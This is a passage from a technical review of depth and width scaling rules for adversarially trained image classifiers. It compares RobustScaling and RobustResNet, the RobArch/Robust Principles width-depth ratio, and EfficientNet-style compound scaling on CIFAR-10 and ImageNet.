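|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 80 | 32×32 | 1.6M | 1.61G | 32% |
| 2 | 14 | 224 | 16×16 | 12.4M | 3.17G | 62% |
| 3 | 7 | 192 | 8×8 | 4.7M | 0.30G | 6% |
| All | 35 | | | 18.7M | 5.08G | |

These totals fit the published comparison. Huang, Lu and colleagues do not tabulate the size of WRN-A1, but they say in the preprint that it has 14 times fewer parameters and 8 times fewer FLOPs than WRN-70-16, which gives about 19 million parameters and 4.9 billion FLOPs.

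WRN-A1's last stage has fewer channels than its second, 192 compared with 224, because the 2:2.5:1 split of widening factors becomes a 2:5:4 split of channels. The last stage accounts for 6% of WRN-A1's FLOPs and a quarter of its parameters, compared with a third and three-quarters for WRN-28-10. The two networks use almost the same number of FLOPs, but WRN-A1 has 74 layers instead of 28.

### The four published sizes

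Huang, Lu and colleagues list networks for budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 billion FLOPs. The parameter counts and FLOPs below are estimated the same way as for WRN-A1.

| Network | Blocks | Widening factors | Channels | Depth share | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 80-224-192 | 0.700 | 18.7M | 5.1G |
| WRN-A2 | 17-17-8 | 7-9-4 | 112-288-256 | 0.677 | 38.3M | 10.8G |
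| WRN-A3 | 22-22-11 | 8-11-5 | 128-352-320 | 0.696 | 75.2M | 20.2G |
| WRN-A4 | 27-28-13 | 10-14-6 | 160-448-384 | 0.694 | 147.2M | 40.4G |

WRN-A2 is furthest from the intended share. For 10 billion FLOPs, the equations give depths of 17.3, 17.3 and 8.7 and widening factors of 6.7, 8.4 and 3.4. The published network has all three widening factors rounded up and the last depth rounded down, so it is a little wider than intended and exceeds 10 billion FLOPs by 8%. Rounding each number to the nearest integer would have given a share of 0.705 and about 9.4 billion FLOPs. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 in the share is probably too small to affect robustness measurably.

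The widening factors also differ slightly from the stated ratio of 2:2.5:1, and in all four networks they are closer to 5:7:3. Rounding explains this for WRN-A1 but not for WRN-A4, where the equations give 10.7, 13.4 and 5.4 and the table lists 10, 14 and 6. Perhaps the researchers used the averages before rounding them to 2:2.5:1. Following the written rule therefore gives a slightly different WRN-A4 from the one they tested.

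All four networks have between 3.5 and 3.7 million parameters per billion FLOPs, whereas standard wide networks have about 7 million. Whatever its effect on robustness, RobustScaling roughly halves the parameter count at equal FLOPs because it makes the last stage so small.

### Depth and width grow as the cube root of compute

A network's FLOPs are proportional to its depth times the square of its width. RobustScaling keeps depth and width in a fixed proportion, so multiplying both by a factor $s$ multiplies the FLOPs by $s\cdot s^2=s^3$. For $F$ in billions, the totals follow:

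$$\sum D_i \approx 20.1\,F^{1/3}, \qquad \sum W_i \approx 8.6\,F^{1/3}$$

The published sizes fit the rule well. From WRN-A1 to WRN-A4, FLOPs rise eightfold, total depth goes from 35 to 68 blocks, and the total widening factor from 15 to 30, so both totals roughly double. Each doubling of FLOPs should multiply both totals by 1.26. Because of rounding, the actual steps vary between 1.20 and 1.33.

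The standard wide networks don't follow the RobustScaling rule. WRN-70-16 takes about 7.5 times the FLOPs of WRN-28-10, with 2.75 times as many blocks and 1.6 times the widening factor. By the RobustScaling rule, the smaller networks are much too shallow, and the larger ones are closer to the right shape. EfficientNet's rule also enlarges the input image, so its exponents for depth and width also differ.

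The cube-root law follows from the assumption that the best depth share is the same at every budget. The evidence for this assumption is that the sweeps at 5 and 20 billion FLOPs both peaked near 0.7. They can rule out a large drift in the best share but not a small one. Suppose the best depth grew as $F^{0.4}$ and the best width as $F^{0.3}$, which would also use the whole budget. The ratio of depth to width would then rise by only 15% between the two sweeps, moving the best share from 0.70 to 0.73. The confidence intervals are probably too wide to exclude that shift. Over a much larger range of compute, the two laws would give clearly different networks, so using RobustScaling far above 40 billion FLOPs is extrapolation.

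### RobustResBlock and the RobustResNet family

In the same study, Huang, Lu and colleagues designed a new residual block, RobustResBlock, and combined it with the scaling rule in their best-known networks, RobustResNet-A1 to A4. In this bottleneck block, a 1×1 convolution halves the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution works on the reduced set, and another 1×1 convolution restores the original number, with normalisation and activation before each convolution. The 3×3 convolution processes the channels in eight slices, feeds the result for one slice into the next, and divides each slice into four separate groups. A squeeze-and-excitation module then rescales each channel by a weight computed from the whole feature map, and an added skip connection lets the signal bypass the rescaling. On a uniform network the size of WRN-70-16, with no change in scaling, they found that RobustResBlock raised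 accuracy under the CW attack from 54.52% to 57.78%.

The RobustResNets have the same number of blocks per stage as the WRN-A networks, but where a WRN-A stage has $c$ channels, the matching RobustResNet stage has $2c$ inside the block and $4c$ at its output. The table gives these two channel counts and the number of blocks for each stage, with the published sizes.

| Network | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Parameters | FLOPs |
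|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustResNet-A1 | 160/320 × 14 | 448/896 × 14 | 384/768 × 7 | 19.2M | 5.11G |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 224/448 × 17 | 576/1152 × 17 | 512/1024 × 8 | 39.0M | 10.8G |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 256/512 × 22 | 704/1408 × 22 | 640/1280 × 11 | 75.9M | 19.9G |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 320/640 × 27 | 896/1792 × 28 | 768/1536 × 13 | 147M | 39.4G |

These blocks have about as many weights as basic ones, though they look much larger. The two 1×1 convolutions together have $16c^2$ weights, the sliced 3×3 convolution has about $c^2$, and the squeeze-and-excitation module adds $0.5c^2$. The total is about $17.5c^2$, compared with $18c^2$ for a basic block. WRN-A1 and RobustResNet-A1 therefore nearly match in parameters and FLOPs, so comparing them isolates the effect of the block. Comparing WRN-A1 with WRN-28-10 isolates the effect of the scaling rule at equal FLOPs, while comparing RobustResNet-A1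 with WRN-28-10 mixes the two effects.

The published specifications appear to contain a few errors. For the first stage of RobustResNet-A1, the supplement lists 80 channels for the 3×3 convolution, but the 1×1 convolution before it has 160, and the two have equal channel counts everywhere else in the family. With 160 channels, the whole network has an estimated 5.1 billion FLOPs and 19.2 million parameters, matching the published figures. With 80, it would have about 4.7 billion FLOPs, so 80 is almost certainly a typo.

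The researchers also understate the size of RobustResNet-A4. In the running text of both the preprint and the supplement, they give it 39.4 million parameters, but their tables list 147 million parameters and 39.4 billion FLOPs, so they evidently copied the FLOP figure. In the same sentence, they write that the network has 120 million fewer parameters than the previous best, which matches the difference between 147 million and WRN-70-16's 267 million. They also list RobustResNet-A2 with both 10.8 and 10.6 billion FLOPs, a difference too small to matter.

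### What the ratio of 7 to 3 means

The depth share depends on the units used for depth and width, because it adds a number of blocks to widening factors, which are multiples of each stage's base channel count. If the base counts had been 8, 16 and 32, the same WRN-A1 network would have widening factors of 10, 14 and 6 and a depth share of 0.54. With the original base counts, its depth share would be 0.82 if depth were measured in convolutional layers instead of blocks.

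This becomes a problem when somebody applies the number 0.7 to another kind of network. It does not matter for a three-stage wide residual network built with the usual conventions. It does not affect the cube-root law either, because two quantities in a fixed proportion stay in a fixed proportion when their units change.

Whether ResNet-50, the usual network for ImageNet, seems too deep or too shallow depends on the base channel counts. It has four stages with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, and its 3×3 convolutions have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. If those channel counts are taken as the base, every widening factor is 1 and the depth share is 16/20, or 0.8, so the network seems too deep. If the base starts at 16 channels, as in a wide residual network, every widening factor is 4 and the share is 16/32, or 0.5, so it seems too shallow. RobustScaling provides no way to choose between the two bases.

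Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Principles* that the fixed ratio covers only three-stage wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, and that it was still unclear how to extend it to the four-stage networks common on ImageNet. Their own rule measures width directly in channels and allows any number of stages.

Changing the block causes a similar problem. RobustResBlock has three convolutions in sequence where a basic block has two, so RobustResNet-A1 has about 105 convolutional layers in its blocks and WRN-A1 has 70, although both have a depth share of 0.7. Huang, Lu and colleagues carried the ratio over from the basic block to RobustResBlock without reporting a new sweep. The RobustResNets' good performance doesn't show that 0.7 is the best share for their block.

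### How the settings were chosen

The grids and the sweep all used CIFAR-10 and one training recipe. According to the preprint, the researchers trained each network for 100 passes over the data in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.1 that they cut tenfold after passes 75 and 90. They set the weight on the consistency penalty in TRADES to 6 for every shape. Wu and colleagues had found that wider networks need a larger weight on the robustness term, so the fixed weight may have put the wide, shallow networks at the low end of the sweep at a disadvantage and moved the apparent optimum towards depth. Tuning the weight at each depth share would show how much of the peak is due to shape.

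The study describes its datasets, training settings and attacks but mentions no validation set. CIFAR-10 has only a training set and a test set, so the researchers probably chose the stage proportions and the depth share on the same test images that they later used to compare the finished networks with others. This normally exaggerates a method's advantage, but the effect is likely to be small here because the rule has a few coarse parameters and the proportions are averages over many networks. Picking the single best of 855 networks would have carried a much greater risk of exaggeration.

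The finished RobustResNets also beat standard networks on CIFAR-100, where nobody had refitted the scaling rule. This is some evidence for the design as a whole, but weaker evidence for the scaling rule, because those networks also include the new block.

The researchers also don't make clear how many times they trained each network in the grids. They write that they repeated every experiment with different random seeds, but also that they trained and evaluated more than 1,200 networks in total. The grids alone contain 855. If the total counts training runs, they must have trained most of the grid networks only once. Averaging over the top-ranked networks would still remove much of the noise, but the ranks of individual networks would be unreliable.

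All the published plots for the grids and the sweep use the CW attack rather than AutoAttack, which the researchers used for their final comparisons. A shape that does well under CW will usually do well under AutoAttack too, although the best depth share may differ.

### Other architectures and other budgets

Huang, Lu and colleagues write that RobustScaling can technically scale any architecture, such as ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets, but their experiments cover only three-stage residual networks with basic blocks or RobustResBlock. Each layer of a DenseNet adds a few channels to those it receives, so a DenseNet has no widening factor in the same sense, and anyone applying the 7:3 ratio to one would first have to decide what the ratio refers to.

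The preprint also calls the rule agnostic to the measure of complexity, meaning that the target could be a parameter count instead of FLOPs. This is partly right, because once the stage proportions are fixed, parameters and FLOPs both grow as depth times width squared, and holding one constant holds the other nearly constant. A sweep at a fixed parameter count would therefore have found the same best share of about 0.7.

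The stage proportions, by contrast, come from comparing networks with equal total depth or width, and equal total depth means equal FLOPs. Under a parameter budget, removing one block from the last stage would free enough parameters for sixteen in the first at the same widening factor, so the best last stage would probably be even smaller than in the 2:2:1 and 2:2.5:1 splits.

The study did not measure memory or running time, so it does not support using the rule to optimize either. Training has to store the output of every block, and deep, narrow networks produce more output for the same FLOPs. WRN-A1's blocks produce about 2.0 million values per image, compared with about 1.1 million for WRN-28-10, so storing them should take about 1.8 times as much memory. WRN-A1's 74 layers also have to run one after another. A designer limited by memory or speed would probably want a depth share below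 0.7.

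## Random sampling on ImageNet: the width-depth ratio

Most residual networks for ImageNet have four stages, but RobustScaling's proportions are for three, so they don't specify how to divide blocks and channels among four. Peng, Xu and colleagues studied this question in two 2023 papers. *RobArch* made networks deeper and narrower at a fixed parameter count and found that depth helped until training broke down. The later paper, *Robust Principles*, sampled networks at random and summarised the best shapes with a single number, the width-depth ratio. RobustScaling's networks with basic blocks fall inside the recommended range, though this depends on how one counts channels.

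### Trading width for depth at 26 million parameters

The researchers started from ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters and 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages. Its bottleneck blocks cut the channels to a quarter before the 3×3 convolution, whereas RobustResBlock halves them. The researchers trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet. To make this feasible, they used the one-step method of Wong and colleagues with a training limit of 5/255 and only 15 passes over the data. They measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD at limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

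They first kept ResNet-50's channel counts and compared 36 arrangements of blocks. The best three-stage and four-stage networks reached about 33% at 4/255, the best five-stage network 29.88%, and the only six-stage network 20.00%. The best network overall was D-5-8-13-1, named after its blocks per stage, which reached 33.33%, compared with 30.43% for ResNet-50. As on CIFAR-10, a small last stage helped. Removing two blocks from the last stage frees enough parameters for thirteen more in the earlier stages, but every block takes about the same FLOPs, so by the block formula D-5-8-13-1 needs about 6.5 billion FLOPs, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet-50.

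The depth-width trial kept roughly these proportions between stages and made the networks deeper as they became narrower. These networks split each 3×3 convolution into two groups, each processing half the channels, and multiply the number of channels by 1.5 per stage instead of 2. All have between 25.2 and 25.7 million parameters, and their FLOPs are estimates.

| Blocks per stage | Channels in the 3×3 convolutions | FLOPs (est.) | Clean accuracy | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
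|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4-1 | 192-288-428-640 | 7.1G | 54.28% | 29.10% | 11.83% |
| 2-4-7-1 | 162-242-364-540 | 8.3G | 57.25% | 31.52% | 13.59% |
| 4-6-10-1 | 144-212-320-476 | 9.7G | 57.08% | 32.32% | 14.46% |
| 5-8-13-1 | 128-192-288-432 | 9.8G | 57.24% | 33.05% | 15.36% |
| 8-12-20-2 | 106-158-236-354 | 10.1G | 57.74% | 33.15% | 14.87% |
| 10-16-26-2 | 94-142-214-320 | 10.3G | 61.36% | 27.23% | 5.67% |
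| 20-32-52-4 | 68-104-154-232 | 10.6G | 55.76% | 31.31% | 13.03% |

Increasing depth from 8 blocks to 27 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by four points, though some of that may come from the nearly 40% increase in compute. Increasing it again to 42 blocks gained 0.10 points at 4/255 but lost 0.49 at 8/255. The researchers took this as a sign of unstable training and chose the 27-block network, 5-8-13-1. Repeated runs of ResNet-50 in *Robust Principles* had standard deviations of 0.15 points at 4/255 and 0.12 at 8/255, so the small gain is within noise, but the loss probably isn't.

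The trial is good evidence for moderate depth at equal parameter counts. It doesn't show how much better 5-8-13-1 is than ResNet-50 at equal FLOPs, because this version of 5-8-13-1 needs about 2.4 times as many FLOPs as ResNet-50.

As in the 2021 grids, combining changes that helped individually brought no further gain. Splitting the 3×3 convolutions into two groups raised ResNet-50 to 32.09%, slower channel growth raised it to 32.04%, and a wider 3×3 convolution in the first two stages raised it to 31.26%. A network with all three changes scored 31.04%, lower than with any one of them alone.

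### Catastrophic overfitting

The network with 54 blocks failed through catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues had seen on CIFAR-10. In this kind of failure, a network trained against a weak attack, usually one-step FGSM, suddenly becomes very good at resisting that attack and loses its robustness to stronger ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) distinguishes this from overfitting to the training images. When it trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped suddenly around the 13th epoch, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. Catastrophic overfitting also differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually (*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, 2025).

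The 54-block network showed partial catastrophic overfitting. It had the highest clean accuracy in the trial and the highest robust accuracy at 2/255 (44.92%), but its robust accuracy fell to 5.67% at 8/255. Peng and colleagues concluded that a designer should add depth in fixed proportions until catastrophic overfitting starts, then use the rest of the parameter budget for width.

This is not a reliable ceiling on depth, though. The network with 108 blocks did not collapse, although it was less robust than the one with 27. ResNet-50 collapsed to less than 1% at every limit when the researchers shrank the filter in its first convolution from 7×7 to 5×5 or 3×3, with no change in depth. The depths that failed at 26 million parameters also trained normally in a wider network with 104 million parameters and a modified block. *RobArch* gives only one result per shape, so the collapse at 54 blocks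 may be partly due to chance.

Other studies also suggest that depth is not the only cause. *ZeroGrad* (2021) finds that WRN-34-10 needed a stronger safeguard against catastrophic overfitting than an 18-layer network, and tentatively attributes this to WRN-34-10's larger number of filters. WRN-34-10 is both deeper and wider, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of depth and width. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) traces the problem to shortcuts that defeat the one-step attack without providing real robustness, and finds that the early layers distort first and most severely. There is still no agreed explanation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a hidden trigger.

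Extra depth can also reduce robust accuracy without causing a collapse. At 104 million parameters, the best network had 7-11-18-1 blocks and reached 43.81% robust accuracy at 4/255. Deeper, narrower networks with 8-13-21-2 and 10-16-26-2 blocks reached 43.09% and 42.85%. Their clean accuracy also fell, whereas it had risen in the collapsed network.

### Sampling shapes at random

*RobArch* varied depth and width along one line of shapes. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues sampled more freely. They drew networks with three to six stages, at most 60 blocks per stage and at most 1,000 channels, in the range of ResNet-50's 26 million parameters. They trained these with the same one-step method and tested them with ten-step PGD at the same three limits. To compare networks with different numbers of stages, they defined the width-depth ratio:

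$$\text{width-depth ratio}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of stages, $D_i$ is the number of blocks in stage $i$, and $W_i$ is the number of channels in its 3×3 convolutions, not a widening factor. The sum excludes the last stage because earlier work found that shrinking that stage improves robustness.

Clean and robust accuracy both correlated negatively with the width-depth ratio, so deeper and narrower networks generally did better. When the ratio was close to zero, however, training became unstable and robustness fell. To find the best range, the researchers took the top 10% of networks at each of the three attack strengths and kept the ratios common to all three groups, which ran from 7.5 to 13.5.

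The edges of this range are probably imprecise. The paper's text gives neither the number of networks nor the size of the correlation. If there were 100 networks, each group would contain only ten, and one unusual network could move an edge. Peng and colleagues also show that networks inside the range have lower errors than those outside it, but they used these same networks to choose the range.

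*RobArch* lists enough results to check the correlation. Among its 22 four-stage networks with ResNet-50's channel counts, excluding ResNet-50 itself, the Spearman correlation between the width-depth ratio and robust accuracy at 4/255 is about −0.73. The most robust of them, D-5-8-13-1, also has the lowest ratio, 16.2. But robust accuracy correlates almost as strongly with the total number of blocks, at about 0.7. Every block in these networks takes about the same FLOPs, so it is unclear from these results whether the gain comes from a better shape or from more compute. The random sample probably has the same problem, because its networks were matched roughly on parameter count but not on FLOPs.

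### The ratio by hand

ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels in the 3×3 convolutions of its first three stages, so its ratio is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{64}{3}+\frac{128}{4}+\frac{256}{6}\right)=32.0$$

The robust version, Ra ResNet-50, has depths of 5, 8, 13 and 1 and listed widths of 36, 72, 140 and 270. Its ratio is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{36}{5}+\frac{72}{8}+\frac{140}{13}\right)=9.0$$

This reshaping was the first of several changes that together raised robust accuracy.

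The same formula can be used to compare RobustScaling's networks with the ImageNet range, a comparison neither team published. The ratios below are calculated from the published shapes. For RobustResNet-A1, these include the channel counts that Huang, Lu and colleagues list, with a likely misprint in the first stage corrected.

| Network | Blocks, without the last stage | Channels, without the last stage | Width-depth ratio |
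|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4-4 | 160-320 | 60.0 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11-11 | 256-512 | 34.9 |
| WRN-A1 | 14-14 | 80-224 | 10.9 |
| WRN-A4 | 27-28 | 160-448 | 11.0 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 14-14 | 160-448 | 21.7 |

WRN-A1 and WRN-A4 are well inside the range from 7.5 to 13.5, and the standard networks are far above it. The two WRN-A networks score almost the same because RobustScaling fixes the ratio at every size. With its stage proportions, the depths are $2k, 2k, k$ and the first two stages have $32m$ and $80m$ channels, so the ratio is $28m/k$. In terms of the depth share $r_D$, this becomes

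$$\text{width-depth ratio}\approx 25.5\,\frac{1-r_D}{r_D}$$

A depth share of 0.7 gives a ratio of 10.9. Inverting the formula converts the ImageNet range to depth shares between 0.65 and 0.77, an interval that includes the peak Huang, Lu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

The two studies used different images, training methods and numbers of stages, and one fixed FLOPs while the other fixed parameters. Their agreement is decent evidence that the standard networks are too shallow and wide for adversarial training. It is weaker evidence for the exact width-depth ratio, partly because the ratio changes with the block type.

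RobustResNet-A1 has the same depth as WRN-A1 and needs nearly the same compute, but its width-depth ratio is twice as high because RobustResBlock's 3×3 convolutions, which need less compute, have twice as many channels. Narrowing RobustResNet-A1 to bring it into the range would correct a difference in units, and there is no evidence that it would improve robustness.

### Two ways of counting channels

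The widths listed for the ImageNet networks are almost certainly channels per group, not total channels. With these widths and ungrouped convolutions, Ra ResNet-50 would have fewer than 10 million parameters instead of 26 million. The largest model in *RobArch* has 128, 256, 504 and 1,008 channels in its 3×3 convolutions, split into two groups. The appendix to *Robust Principles* lists a network with the same depths and exactly half these widths, and the two papers report identical accuracies for it.

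Counting all the channels gives Ra ResNet-50 a ratio of 18 instead of 9, putting it outside the recommended range. The written definition seems to require this count, and the figure of 32 for ResNet-50 is based on it.

The paper does not make clear whether the random sample counted total channels or channels per group. If its networks also had two groups and the count was per group, the ratio would range from 15 to 27 in total channels, and WRN-A1 would fall below that range. The corresponding depth shares would be 0.49 to 0.63, still well above the 0.29 of WRN-28-10 and the 0.41 of WRN-70-16, but below RobustScaling's 0.7. The *RobArch* trial fits the per-group reading somewhat better. Counted per group, the chosen 5-8-13-1 network has a ratio of 12, inside the sampled range, and the collapsed network has a ratio of 4.4, below it. Counted in total channels, the chosen network's ratio of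 24 is outside the range and the collapsed network's 8.8 is inside it.

Converting each width to that of a basic block with the same number of weights puts different blocks on roughly the same scale, though it ignores the number of layers in a block. The converted width-depth ratio is about 11 for both WRN-A1 and RobustResNet-A1, 15 for Ra ResNet-50, 31 for ResNet-50 and 60 for WRN-28-10. The robust networks are therefore much deeper and narrower than the standard ones with or without the conversion. The apparent match between 11 and the middle of the published range may be partly a coincidence.

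### A range is not a growth law

RobustScaling gives one shape for each FLOP target, whereas the width-depth rule allows any ratio within a range. At fixed FLOPs and fixed proportions between stages, a network at the lower edge of the range has about 48% more blocks and 18% fewer channels than one at the upper edge. A designer could also move from the lower edge to the upper edge by adding only width, which would more than triple FLOPs, or from the upper edge to the lower edge by adding only depth, which would increase them by 80%.

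Peng and colleagues did not grow their networks along a fixed path either. They mainly added depth from 26 to 46 million parameters and added only width from 46 to 104 million. The listed ratio fell from 9.0 to 7.6 and then rose to 11.6. For CIFAR, they built networks with ungrouped basic blocks, whose ratio fell from 12.6 at 27 million parameters to 10.6 at 267 million. These shapes are workable at several sizes, but they sampled around only one size, so the results cannot show whether the best ratio changes with model size.

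The average can also fall inside the range when the individual stages do not. In WRN-A1, for example, the ratio is 5.7 in the first stage and 16 in the second. The average also excludes the last stage, so adding two blocks to the last stage of Ra ResNet-50 would add roughly 8 million parameters and leave its ratio at 9. A designer who uses the ratio therefore needs a separate rule for the last stage, such as limiting it to a single block, as in D-5-8-13-1.

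The ratio also doesn't account for input resolution. Doubling the height and width of the input roughly quadruples a network's FLOPs without changing its ratio. The range comes from ImageNet networks at one resolution, so it doesn't show whether larger images need more depth.

### Whether one-step training sets the lower edge

The instability near zero may come from the training method. One-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, so some deep, narrow networks may have scored badly because their training collapsed rather than because their shape was poor. With ten-step training, the best range might extend to lower ratios.

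*RobArch* trained ResNet-50, an intermediate design and its final small network with both one-step and standard adversarial training. Both methods ranked the networks in the same order, with robust accuracies at 4/255 of 30.43%, 36.61% and 39.88% under one-step training and 39.66%, 45.67% and 48.19% under standard training. This supports using one-step training to rank networks quickly when they train normally. None of the three was near collapse, so the test cannot show where the lower edge belongs.

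The CIFAR-10 sweep suggests that one-step training does not fully explain the decline. Huang, Lu and colleagues used ten attack steps, and robustness still fell once the depth share went well above 0.7. By the formula above, a share of 0.9 corresponds to a width-depth ratio of only 2.8. Very deep, narrow networks therefore seem to have another weakness, perhaps because they are hard to train. The sweep does not show whether the decline on ImageNet would start at a ratio of 7.5.

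Researchers could repeat the random sample with a safeguard against catastrophic overfitting, such as the method in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, which adds only about 7% overhead to FGSM training. If the deep, narrow networks then did well, the lower edge would mostly reflect the training method.

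## How robust rules differ from EfficientNet-style rules

The robust rules for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both produce networks that are deeper and narrower than the standard ones. RobustScaling's networks have this shape because the smallest of them is already deep and narrow. As the budget grows, RobustScaling increases depth and width at the same rate, whereas EfficientNet's rule increases depth faster than width.

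### EfficientNet's rule

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, enlarge three dimensions of a baseline network together: depth, width and the resolution of the input image. One number, $\phi$, sets the size, and the multipliers are

$$\text{depth}=1.2^{\phi},\qquad \text{width}=1.1^{\phi},\qquad \text{resolution}=1.15^{\phi}$$

FLOPs grow in proportion to depth, to the square of width and to the square of resolution. Tan and Le therefore required the product of depth, width squared and resolution squared to be about 2 at $\phi=1$, so that each unit of $\phi$ roughly doubles the compute. The rounded constants give $1.2\times1.1^2\times1.15^2=1.92$. Their reason for the rule is that a larger image needs more layers to cover the same part of the scene and more channels to capture the finer detail.

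An automated search produced EfficientNet's baseline, EfficientNet-B0, which needs 0.39 billion FLOPs. Tan and Le then set $\phi=1$ and ran a small grid search over the three multipliers to choose the constants, so they compared networks about twice the size of B0. They kept the best constants for every larger network up to EfficientNet-B7, which needs 37 billion FLOPs, about 95 times as many as B0. They acknowledged that searching around a larger network might give better constants, but it would have taken too much compute. RobustScaling relies less on extrapolation, since its largest network needs only twice the FLOPs of the networks in its larger sweep.

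To test the rule on clean accuracy, Tan and Le scaled the same baselines in one dimension at a time and compared the results at similar FLOPs:

| Scaling method | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% (0.4G) | 76.0% (4.1G) |
| Depth × 4 | 79.0% (1.8G) | 78.1% (16.2G) |
| Width × 2 | 78.9% (1.8G) | 77.7% (14.7G) |
| Resolution × 2 | 79.1% (1.9G) | 77.5% (16.4G) |
| All three | 81.1% (1.8G) | 78.8% (16.7G) |

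Compound scaling beat scaling the best single dimension by 2.0 points on EfficientNet-B0 but by only 0.7 points on ResNet-50, so its advantage depends a good deal on the baseline.

### Later rules for clean accuracy

Three later studies reached conclusions that conflict with EfficientNet's rule and with each other. In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) sampled populations of four-stage networks and trained them on ImageNet, which led to the RegNet family. The best networks had about 20 blocks at every compute budget, so nearly all the extra compute went into width. A fixed image resolution of 224 pixels was best, even at high FLOPs.

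Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021), in *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*, looked at running time. They counted a network's activations, the values that its convolutions output, and found that these predict running time on graphics processors much better than FLOPs do. For scaled versions of one network, the correlation with running time was at least 0.99 for activations and 0.81 for FLOPs. Multiplying FLOPs by $s$ through width alone multiplies activations by only $\sqrt{s}$, whereas doing it through depth or resolution multiplies them by $s$. The study therefore put 80% of the growth in FLOPs into width and 10% each into depth and resolution:

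$$\text{depth}=s^{0.1},\qquad \text{width}=s^{0.4},\qquad \text{resolution}=s^{0.05}$$

Networks scaled with this mostly-width rule were about as accurate as compound-scaled networks and much faster. A RegNet that Dollár and colleagues scaled to 15.5 billion FLOPs took 16.4 minutes per pass over ImageNet, while EfficientNet-B4 took 19.2 minutes even though it needs only 4.4 billion FLOPs.

In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) concluded that no single scaling rule fits every training regime. They trained ResNets with many combinations of depth, width and resolution. With 10 passes over ImageNet, adding width gave the best accuracy for a given running time. With 350 passes, adding depth was clearly better, and with 100 passes the better choice depended on resolution. They suggest that width adds more parameters than depth and so leads to more overfitting in long training.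 Their ResNet-RS networks add depth where overfitting is a risk and width otherwise, and increase resolution more slowly than EfficientNet does.

Bello and colleagues also criticised fitting a rule on small networks or short training runs and then extrapolating it. EfficientNet's constants, for example, were fitted on a small network and then used for larger ones. This criticism applies less to RobustScaling, but that rule was fitted with a single training length of 100 passes.

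### Growth rates compared

None of these papers compares its growth rates with those of a robust rule, so the comparison here is a calculation from the published constants. One unit of $\phi$ multiplies EfficientNet's FLOPs by 1.92 and its depth by 1.2. Depth therefore grows as FLOPs to the power

$$\frac{\ln 1.2}{\ln 1.92}\approx 0.28$$

The same calculation gives 0.15 for width and 0.21 for resolution. The published networks follow these powers closely. From B0 to B7, a 95-fold increase in FLOPs should multiply resolution by 2.65, and resolution actually rises from 224 to 600 pixels, a factor of 2.68.

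RobustScaling does not change resolution, so a fair comparison must fix resolution in the other rules too. If depth and width keep EfficientNet's constants, one unit of $\phi$ multiplies FLOPs by only $1.2\times1.1^2=1.45$, and the powers rise to 0.49 for depth and 0.26 for width. The last two columns of the table show the effect of fixing resolution in each rule.

| Rule | Depth | Width | Resolution | Depth, resolution frozen | Width, resolution frozen |
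|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| RobustScaling | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mostly width (Dollár and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| RegNet trend | about 0 | about 0.5 | 0 | about 0 | about 0.5 |

With cube-root growth, RobustScaling adds depth more slowly than EfficientNet's constants would at a fixed resolution, but faster than the two later clean rules that favour width. The table omits ResNet-RS because it has no fixed exponents.

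The frozen version of EfficientNet is used here only for comparison. Tan and Le justified extra depth partly by the larger image, so a new grid search at a fixed resolution might have produced other constants. But the powers of 0.49 for depth and 0.26 for width are almost the same as the 0.5 and 0.25 given by a simple rule that Dollár and colleagues tested, in which depth and width each account for half of the growth in FLOPs.

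The choice of growth rate matters a lot when scaling up WRN-A1, RobustScaling's smallest network. WRN-A1 has 35 blocks, a total widening factor of 15 and a depth share of 0.70. The table gives the shape each rate produces after an eightfold increase in FLOPs, to about 40 billion.

| Growth rule | Total blocks | Total widening factor | Depth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, resolution frozen | 97 | 26 | 0.79 |
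| RobustScaling | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Mostly width, resolution frozen | 44 | 38 | 0.54 |
| Width only | 35 | 42 | 0.45 |

An EfficientNet-style rule would thus turn WRN-A1 into a deeper and narrower network than RobustScaling does.

The best growth rate for robustness is uncertain. If the best depth share were 0.70 at 5 billion FLOPs, it would rise to 0.76 at 20 billion under EfficientNet's frozen constants, or fall to 0.54 if only width grew. The two sweeps by Huang, Lu and colleagues are decent evidence against growing width alone, but they are too noisy to distinguish 0.70 from 0.76, so they provide little evidence against EfficientNet's growth rate.

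Clean accuracy is not very sensitive to the exact powers either. Dollár and colleagues got similar accuracy from EfficientNet-B0 whether they split the growth in FLOPs evenly among depth, width and resolution or put 80% of it into width. Small differences between the powers in clean and robust scaling rules may therefore have little practical effect.

### The starting shape matters more

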